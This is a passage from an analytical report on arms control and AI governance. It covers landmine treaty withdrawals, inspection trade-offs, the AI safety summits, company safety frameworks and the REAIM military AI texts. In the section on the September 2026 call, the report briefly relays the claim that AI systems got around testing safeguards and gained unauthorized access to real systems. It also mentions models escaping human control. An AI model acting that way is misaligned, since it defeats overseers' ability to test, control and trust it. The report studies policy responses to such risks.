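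The treaty has no inspectorate. Members file annual reports, which the campaign checks against other evidence. *Landmine Monitor*, which the campaign has published every year since 1999, draws on researchers around the world, field visits, news reports and social media. Its editors say it is not a technical verification system, but it reports problems that the treaty's own procedures might miss. According to the campaign, Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline. Ukraine officially declares that it makes no antipersonnel mines, but Ukrainian volunteer groups have posted online about printing thousands of them for drones to drop. The campaign exists to promote the ban, which is a reason to check its judgements, but it reports problems among members as readily as among non-members.

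Governments can also challenge each other. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of laying mines that had maimed Thai soldiers on their border, and used the treaty's procedure to request clarification through the UN Secretary-General. Cambodia said the mines were old. A British mine expert who examined the photographs thought the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. No investigation has settled the question, but Cambodia denied the accusation and did not try to justify laying mines, so both governments still treated the ban as binding.

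### Five withdrawals

In October 2024 Finland and its Nordic neighbours told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that they remained committed to the Mine Ban Treaty and urged every state to join. On 2 December, 173 states voted for the annual resolution on the treaty, the highest total since the first vote in 1997. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, and two weeks later Finland announced that it would prepare to leave too. All five had regularly voted for the resolution.

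The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty had 166 members in November 2025 and 162 by June 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). Five departures from 166 would leave 161, so another state must have joined.

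The four defence ministers said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but had to prepare for a changing environment. But a Latvian military assessment had advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and Latvia's commander said more modern weapons could do the job better. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was currently no need to leave. By then Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was almost three years old, so military need does not fully explain the timing.

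Membership of the Mine Ban Treaty fell by only about 2 percent, but five of the eight members that had a land border with Russia left. Ukraine, a sixth, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, although the text allows neither suspension nor withdrawal by a state at war. The other two are Norway and Belarus, which is Russia's ally. The norm lost most of the members for which obeying it had become risky, while more than 150 states that face no such threat remained in the treaty.

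Still, the withdrawals are evidence that the treaty had constrained these five states, since a government has no reason to leave a treaty that doesn't restrict it. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, and *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) criticises its plan to buy as many again. All five states gave the required six months' notice and remained bound until it expired. The Soviet Union, by contrast, stayed in the BWC and secretly violated it, which was far worse for the norm than an open departure but did not lower the count.

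At least 22 other members, along with the African Group, publicly expressed concern, and the UN Secretary-General launched a campaign to defend the norm, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the overall response relatively muted. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

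### Why so few treaties allow inspectors

Inspection worked well for the INF Treaty, but governments rarely accept it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections can make a state easier to attack. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. A workable deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and often no level of inspection does both.

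Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The left side is what the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the arming state is if it succeeds in arming than if it is caught. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ, and δ is the discount factor on the future, a number below 1.

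Suppose the disputed stakes are worth 10. In a war, the watching state would get 7, the other state would get 1, and the fighting would destroy 2, so S is 2. Once newly armed, the other state could secure 7, so G is 6. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2 and k is 0.1, the expected gain from cheating is 0.98.

| What the watching state learns | Chance that cheating comes to light | Reward at risk | Expected loss from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
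|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what satellites and spies can see (τ = 0.3) | 44% | 2 | 0.79 | No |
| Inspectors see the banned weapon and nothing else (τ = 0.6) | 68% | 2 | 1.22 | Yes |
| Inspectors also learn where to strike (τ = 0.6) | 68% | 0.5 | 0.31 | No |

In the bottom row, the inspectors' knowledge raises the value of a surprise attack from 7 to 8.5. The watching state will now keep the deal only if it gets at least 8.5. That leaves 1.5 for the other state, 0.5 more than it would get in a war, which is too little to stop it from cheating.

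Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had little left to hide, because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France would not accept general arms limits without inspections, and Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

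The INF Treaty fits this account, because it abolished a whole class of missiles. Except at Votkinsk, inspectors had little need to examine the missiles that each side was keeping, and any banned missile they found would prove a violation. Even so, in 1987 the United States retreated from its own proposal for inspections at any place and time, once it seemed the Soviet Union might accept and American sites would have to open too. A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and an inspector who can tell them apart will learn the plant's trade secrets.

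The trade-off does not explain why Moscow refused inspections for decades and then accepted them within a few years. Domestic politics probably explains more of that change than Coe and Vaynman allowed in 2019. New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) suggests that the book gives domestic politics more weight, since uncertainty from leadership changes and social unrest can make rivals readier to agree.

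### Would AI be easier to inspect than missiles?

Limits on military AI would mostly be harder to verify than limits on missiles. An SS-20 was over 16 metres long and needed launchers, crews and bases, whereas software has no physical size and a government can copy it in seconds. Two drones may be identical except that one waits for an operator's approval before it fires, and a commander could change that setting after the inspectors had left. To do better, inspectors would have to read the code or test the system, which would show them how it recognizes targets and how to fool it. That would put many military AI systems in the bottom row of the table.

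*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation. It considers how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Both factors make cooperation on AI difficult. The same model may summarize medical records and intelligence reports, and opening it to inspectors could expose a company's most valuable asset as well as a military one.

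Training the largest models is the exception because it takes data centres full of specialized chips that few companies can make, and satellites can see the buildings and their power supply. Countries could check a limit on such training by counting physical objects. But seeing the buildings does not show what the chips are computing, and the limit would not cover a weapon that runs on a small chip inside a drone.

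Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem with devices that show whether a warhead matches its declaration without revealing its design. A comparable device might confirm that a data centre was staying below an agreed limit while keeping the model secret. No arms control treaty has yet relied on either kind of device.

Some campaigners want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Geneva talks, which require consensus, as was done for landmines. Civil society could monitor mines because they stay in the ground and injure people whom researchers can interview. But the wreckage of a drone seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target, so volunteer monitors would have much less evidence.

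## The Bletchley Declaration and the AI summits after it

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to agree a statement about its dangers. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Both the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most powerful models, accepted the text. The governments did not try to limit AI development or use, so the problem of inspection did not arise.

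Strictly, the Bletchley Declaration's list of countries records attendance. The list appears under the words "The countries represented were", and nobody signed the declaration as they would sign a treaty. New Zealand, which had not attended, joined on 23 October 2024 and brought the total to 29, though people still usually cite 28.

The governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and singled out the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that the companies building such models have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. They also planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them.

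The declaration contains few, if any, commitments that a government could break. The participants "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" developers to be open about their plans and "recognise" that national approaches may differ. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times in total, once in the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. An outsider could check perhaps two of the statements. In one, the governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did. In the other, they resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety, but they named no sum, date or responsible body. The declaration had almost no depth, which helps to explain why the United States and China could both accept it.

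A smaller group went further on the second day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed plans for governments to test frontier models. The governments would invest in their own testing capacity, have outsiders evaluate models before and after release, and share the results where they safely could. These plans were also hedged ("depending on their circumstances"), but they describe actions that an observer could check for. Eighteen of the 28 Bletchley countries, including China and India, took no part.

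### From 28 names to 88

The participants in the testing plan met again at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) names the same ten countries and the EU. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

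Other sources counted the signatories differently. Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* gave 28 countries for the ministers' statement, apparently by counting the EU as a country. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert lists 34 states for the leaders' declaration because it enters every EU member separately. Both methods are defensible, but the second gives more than three times the number of countries that attended, which was ten.

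The number of countries fell only from 28 in the Bletchley Declaration to 27 in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Mexico and New Zealand joined, while Brazil, Ireland and China dropped out. China's absence mattered far more than the drop of one in the total.

The subject had also begun to widen. South Korea's science minister, quoted in the UK government's press release, described the goals as safety, innovation and inclusion. But the ministers went further than Bletchley on one point. According to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, they committed to developing shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds.

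The closing statement of France's AI Action Summit, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, dealt mainly with access, competition, jobs and energy use, and safety was one item among many. France listed 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China signed, but the United States refused. Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain, which had started the summit series, also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its spokesman complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

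India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and announced that 88 countries and international organizations had endorsed the summit's declaration. Of these, 86 were states, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration's themes were development, skills, access to computing power and the use of AI in science. Its section on security relies largely on voluntary measures by industry, and the joint projects attached to the declaration are also voluntary.

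| Text | Governments | United States | China | United Kingdom | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Risks of frontier AI |
| Testing statement, November 2023 | 10 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Government testing of models |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Safety, innovation, inclusion |
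| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | The same, with risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Access, sustainability, jobs |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 and two organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Development and uses of AI |

The signatory counts of 28, 58 and 86 are for texts about different things, though plotted together they resemble the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink described. The United States agreed to a statement about catastrophic risk in 2023 and to one about development in 2026, and the second signature is no evidence that it still held the view behind the first. Until the autumn of 2026, no more than about ten governments supported testing frontier models, the most demanding idea of the series.

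The word "safety" in a summit's name is no better a guide to the strength of the norms it produces than the number of signatories. In November 2026 Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the closing document as a call for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a framework on AI risks within a year.

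### What the safety institutes owe to Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration cannot have caused Britain to create its AI Safety Institute, although Britain launched the institute at the summit and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed it among the results. Britain had set up a taskforce on frontier models in the spring of 2023 with an initial £100 million, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October, six days before the declaration, that the taskforce would become a permanent institute.

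The summit itself may have led Sunak to move faster, since a host wants something to announce. Simmons and Hopkins make the same point about monetary reforms made shortly before signing. The American case looks similar. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London on 1 November, announced an American institute. Biden's staff had been working on the order for months, so the summit probably affected its date more than its content.

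Bletchley more plausibly influenced the institutes that followed. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea did so that November. In Seoul the leaders agreed to link such bodies, and the UK government announced that members would share information about models, their capabilities and their risks. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, all but one from the group that had backed the testing plan. Most other Bletchley countries have no such institute, though India has created one and several Chinese organizations have formed a looser association. Japan, Canada and South Korea might well have created something similar without the summits, but the summits plausibly made them want counterparts to the British and American institutes.

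Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for its first year, while the British one eventually received about £66 million a year, although most of the companies whose models it wanted to test were American. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work to focus on crime, cyberattacks and weapons. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test models for cyber and biological risks, and was also assigned to evaluate foreign AI systems and guard against what the administration considered burdensome regulation abroad. By the end of 2025 the international network had also removed "safety" from its name.

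The British institute kept most of its technical staff and programme after its name changed, and had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The American institute changed more, because its new remit includes competing with other countries, some of which had promised at Bletchley to cooperate. Neither change affected the signatory count, which still includes the United States. Governments leaving the Mine Ban Treaty have to give notice, but the Bletchley Declaration has no parties, so no country can leave it.

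### Access to models, and domestic law

An institute can test a model before release only if the developer hands it over. Sunak had said in June 2023 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models, so this promise also predates Bletchley. Results were slow to appear. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and in the following months it and the British institute published joint pre-release tests of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1. These tests are the clearest examples of conduct that matches the testing statement.

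Access remained voluntary, however. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the main safety documentation weeks later. *Time* magazine reported that the British institute received the model after the public did. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledges. Google said it was honouring them, and no government had the power to settle the dispute.

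In 2026 the United States stopped foreign governments, companies and individuals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which can find weaknesses in software. MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* reported that the EU responded by asking for cooperation. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the suspension as brief and argues that the two sides need a dedicated forum for such disputes. They had agreed in 2023 to share test results with the countries where a model would be deployed, but that understanding evidently did not give the Europeans a channel they could rely on in this case.

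Domestic law shows even less sign of the declaration's influence. China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eleven weeks before the summit. They mostly regulate content. Developers of public services that can influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a framework that covers loss of human control, which is closer to Bletchley's subject, but companies do not have to follow it.

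The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on the final text in December 2023. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks and to report incidents. Parliament had pressed for rules on such models before the Bletchley summit. In the last weeks of negotiations, the dispute was over whether to weaken those rules, and France and Germany, which had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, favoured voluntary codes.

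Britain passed no AI regulation. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* noted at the time that some people wanted governments to go further and faster. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In the United States, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, including its requirement that developers report safety tests to the government. Although all four had endorsed the same declaration, China and the EU regulated for reasons of their own, Britain did not regulate, and the United States regulated and then stopped.

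### What companies promised in Seoul

The summit promises that were easiest to check came from companies. In Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below those thresholds.

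Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, some after the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before they signed, so the pledge might have prompted only the other nine. That is still a larger change in conduct than any traceable to Bletchley, and a few of the nine had shown little earlier interest in such frameworks.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost no company had set numerical limits on the risk it would accept or defined the capabilities at which it would pause development, although thresholds for stopping were central to the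 Seoul promise.

These scores do not mean that companies kept a third or less of their commitments. The criteria go beyond the pledge, and the researchers work for SaferAI, a French group that wants stricter risk management. They also graded what companies wrote, which may not reflect how carefully their engineers work. The finding about thresholds does bear directly on the pledge, though. The firms that published frameworks produced a document by the deadline, which anyone could check, but mostly left vague the thresholds that might one day force them to give up a product.

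### Bletchley as a first meeting

Britain never claimed that the declaration would bind anyone. When it announced the text, the UK government (2023) spoke of a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks, and its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gave the purpose of the meeting as identifying next steps. If the aim was to get the right governments talking, one ought to count attendance. It would also be unfair to blame a first meeting for failing to set up inspections, which the nuclear powers took decades to accept.

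By this standard the scientific side went well. Governments at Bletchley agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, followed by the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Thirty countries, including China, nominated members of the advisory panel for the first report. This probably would not have happened without the summit. However, the United States, which has the most frontier developers, no longer backed the 2026 edition, and so had left the part of Bletchley that had worked best.

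Cooperation between governments went less well, and it held up mainly within the smaller group. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has a "limited number" of participants reporting on how they were fulfilling the Bletchley commitments. That might have grown into regular peer review, as happens with some economic agreements, but the later hosts built their summits around other subjects. The ten governments in the institutes' network went on running joint tests, and the testing statement describes what they agreed to better than the declaration does.

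China's presence at Bletchley seems to have achieved more after the first day than sceptics could claim. Chinese officials and scientists stayed involved in the scientific report, and China's government had accepted in writing that frontier models might escape human control. Chinese or foreign officials can cite that when they raise the subject with the Chinese government. This is a modest use for a declaration, and it depends much more on who endorsed it than on how many did.

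### The September 2026 call

In September 2026 the leaders of two small countries tried a different kind of text, an appeal that *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) describes as a joint initiative of Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Støre had been telephoning colleagues after warnings from inside the AI industry. He said governments would have stepped in if the leaders of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

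The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) states that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. Its signatories ask for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and coordinate their standards, and UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. The Bletchley Declaration contains neither the word "mandatory" nor the word "verification".

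Even this short list is easy to miscount. When the two leaders launched the call on 21 September, 20 countries and the European Commission had joined. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), correctly mentions 22 leaders, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Reading 22 as the number of countries overstates it by two. By the next day, 21 countries had joined, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

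Only ten of the 20 governments asking for mandatory tests had been at Bletchley. The 20 did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, so they had direct authority over few of the companies that would have to take the tests. Stanciuc pointed out that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

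Some of those gaps closed in November, when President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies for a Paris Call for AI safety and security that cites the September text. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and Britain. Far fewer governments signed than in New Delhi, but nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose own government did not. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Google, Meta and xAI all signed in Seoul but are not on the Paris list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth.

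The details of the Paris Call were still changing on the day leaders signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. It names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent tasks, while the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The difference matters because the pledge is about outside checks, and it is unclear which wording the first six governments had approved.

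It is at least possible to check whether signatories act on either text. The Paris signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, so one test is whether that repository exists in a year. The test for the September call is national law. Eight of the 20 launch countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, so the demand is close to existing practice there. A law on testing before release in Australia, Canada, Singapore or any of the other nine non-EU countries would be better evidence that the call had an effect, because those governments would be taking on a duty they did not have when they signed.

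## The REAIM summits on military AI

The Bletchley texts and their successors mostly concern civilian AI. Governments have discussed military AI at a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The two governments wanted a broader discussion than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons allow. The summits cover intelligence, planning and logistics as well as weapons, and include companies and researchers as well as states. The organizers have excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

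Each summit closed with a non-binding text that governments could endorse. The Hague text (February 2023) had 57 endorsers, the Seoul text (September 2024) had 61, and the A Coruña text (February 2026) had between 34 and 45, depending on the date of the count. Because the texts became more demanding each time, the totals do not measure support for the same thing, and they do not by themselves show that the norm grew a little and then weakened sharply.

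### What the three texts ask of states

The Hague Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 paragraphs, most of which record what the participants "recognise", "acknowledge" or "welcome". The participants pledged to work to ensure that humans remain responsible for decisions when armed forces use AI. Paragraph 19 invited states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles for military AI, so a government that already had a strategy had nothing left to do. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* called the text modest and reported experts' complaints that it was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones.

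The Seoul text, the Blueprint for Action, lists the uses that need most attention, including weapons, cyber operations and decision-support systems, which analyse information and suggest options or targets to commanders. It also encourages legal reviews and exchanges of good practice. The word "commit" occurs three times in the published text (REAIM, 2024), twice about holding further discussions and once about cooperation on building knowledge and skills. The governments committed to discussing measures such as testing protocols and national oversight, but not to adopting them. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from a Singapore research school, argued that the text would achieve little unless countries spent money on carrying it out.

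Spain wanted its summit to turn the agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to *Summit 2026* by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) contains several such measures. Endorsers are to train operators before they use a system in the field, keep audit trails, carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, and test each system for its intended uses. They are to write the testing requirements into doctrine and procurement, and to encourage appointing a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. An outsider could check whether endorsers had done some of this, which was hardly possible with the text from The Hague.

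The measures are still recommendations, which the governments invite "all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow. One is to "consider" risk assessments before deployment. Some also describe duties that many endorsers already had. For example, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, whether or not they contain AI.

None of the three REAIM texts requires governments to report on what they have done, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty requires annual reports from its members. In The Hague and Seoul, participants encouraged each other to exchange good practices. In A Coruña, they agreed that states could voluntarily share information about their policies and legal reviews where this was consistent with national security. Audit trails and incident reports stay within each country.

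### What the Global Commission asked for

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) announced at the first summit that a Global Commission would clarify what military AI is and how states should govern it. The Commission's final report, published in September 2025, made five core recommendations. The governments in A Coruña took note of the report, but RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds only two of the five in their text. The two are to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life.

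The Commission's other three proposals would have created a legally binding agreement that humans will retain control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge. RSIS thinks states were wary of the cost of new institutions, and that nuclear-armed states did not want any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. A paragraph on regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs partly covers the expert network, but the governments did not set one up.

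The reluctance of nuclear-armed states can explain why there was no binding agreement, but not why a weaker clause on human control over nuclear weapons disappeared after the Seoul summit. The endorsers in Seoul, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States, had stressed that it was "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States could easily accept this clause because they had made the same promise in almost the same words in 2022, in a paper for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, although the rest of it is more specific than the Seoul text.

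### Four counts of one declaration

The hosts in A Coruña first announced 34 endorsers. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), counted 35 of the 85 countries attending. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45.

| Count | Endorsers | Share of the 85 states attending | Share of the 193 UN members |
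|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts' first announcement | 34 | 40% | 18% |
| Reuters, 5 February | 35 | 41% | 18% |
| RSIS, 26 February | 40 | 47% | 21% |
| Spanish foreign ministry's later list | 45 | 53% | 23% |

In February, most of the governments at the summit had not endorsed the text. The number of endorsements later rose to more than half the number of governments that attended, but this is only an approximate measure of support among attendees, because a government can endorse without having attended. Ministers often need approval from their capitals, so a count taken on the last day of a summit partly measures how quickly governments give that approval.

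Comparisons between summits also depend on which count is used. Reuters reported more than 60 signatories in The Hague, but the list that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published has 57 names, including Palestine, which is not a UN member. The Seoul total of 61 comes from *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), which South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two days after the summit closed. The number of signatories then fell in A Coruña, by 26 using Reuters' count of 35 or by 16 using the Spanish list.

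The totals also don't show turnover. Of the 57 governments that endorsed in The Hague in 2023, 33 are on the third list, from Spain, and 24 are missing, while 12 others have joined. Seven of the eight Arab governments from the first list are missing, and Ghana, Kenya and Senegal are new. Members of the Council of Europe made up 61 percent of the first list and 69 percent of the third. Simmons and Jo regard a varied group of supporters as a sign of a strong norm, and by that standard support had narrowed.

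Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all left the Mine Ban Treaty that winter, endorsed in The Hague but are not on the Spanish list. Finland also left the treaty but endorsed the A Coruña text, as did Norway and Ukraine, so the four absences don't show that the states closest to Russia no longer want any limits on their weapons. The list is also undated, so some of the missing governments may have endorsed late.

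### Why fewer governments endorsed

The depth of the commitments may explain the difference in endorsements. The most demanding text attracted the fewest endorsers, as Downs and colleagues would predict. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones that accept them.

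Delegates also told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the concern at the time that Washington might annex Greenland. The summit also took place later than planned, and RSIS thinks the delay reduced momentum.

The depth of the commitments probably does not explain the two most important absences, since China had already declined to endorse the softer text in Seoul and the United States had turned against international AI governance in general during 2025. Depth may well explain some of the less important absences, but the list of endorsers does not include reasons, and few governments have published theirs.

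### Weighting the count by military spending

An endorsement count gives Malta the same weight as China. One way to correct for this is to add up the endorsers' military budgets and divide by the world total. SIPRI (2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion and lists the 40 largest spenders, which account for 94 percent of it. The table uses the 2025 figures for all three summits, so the share changes only when the list of endorsers does. It omits endorsers outside the top 40, which would add a few percentage points at most.

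| Summit | Endorsers | Share of UN members | Share of world military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 | 29% | 72% |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | 32% | At least 50% |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | 23% | 28% |

The Seoul figure is a minimum because it counts only governments named in the press. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article, lists nine, and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* adds Germany. If every government from The Hague except China had endorsed again, along with Ukraine and Pakistan, the share would have been about 64 percent.

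The number of endorsing states rose by four between The Hague and Seoul, but their combined share of world military spending very probably fell. China, which accounts for 12 percent of that spending, endorsed at The Hague but not at Seoul. Ukraine and Pakistan together add about 3 percent, and the budgets of India, Saudi Arabia and Israel would not have made up the difference even if all three had endorsed too. The number of endorsing states fell by about a fifth between The Hague and A Coruña, and their share of spending fell by about three-fifths.

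The United States and China account for most of that fall. With both countries excluded from the calculation, the endorsers' share of military spending was 49 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2026. The share held steady despite ten fewer endorsers, largely because Ukraine, which now has the world's seventh-largest military budget, had joined. The raw count therefore exaggerates the loss of support among the other military powers and greatly understates the significance of the two largest leaving.

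Military spending is a crude measure of a country's importance in military AI because it includes soldiers' pay, fuel and nuclear submarines. SIPRI has to estimate China's spending, and converting it at market exchange rates understates what it can buy. Israel has used AI extensively to generate targets in Gaza, but its budget gives it the same weight as Italy. The United States accounts for a third of the total, so a change of administration there can move the weighted share by 33 points. The weighting shows that the endorsers in 2026 were a much smaller part of world military power, but not whether any of them behaved differently.

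### British, Dutch and South Korean policy before and after

Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea endorsed all three texts and each hosted or co-hosted a summit, so if endorsement changes conduct, it should change theirs.

Britain published its defence AI strategy in June 2022, eight months before the first summit, in The Hague. An accompanying policy set out five ethical principles, including human responsibility and reliability, and rejected weapons that identify and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context. Britain had therefore already done what states at the summit would ask of each other. In November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It requires defence organizations to assess ethical risks and appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

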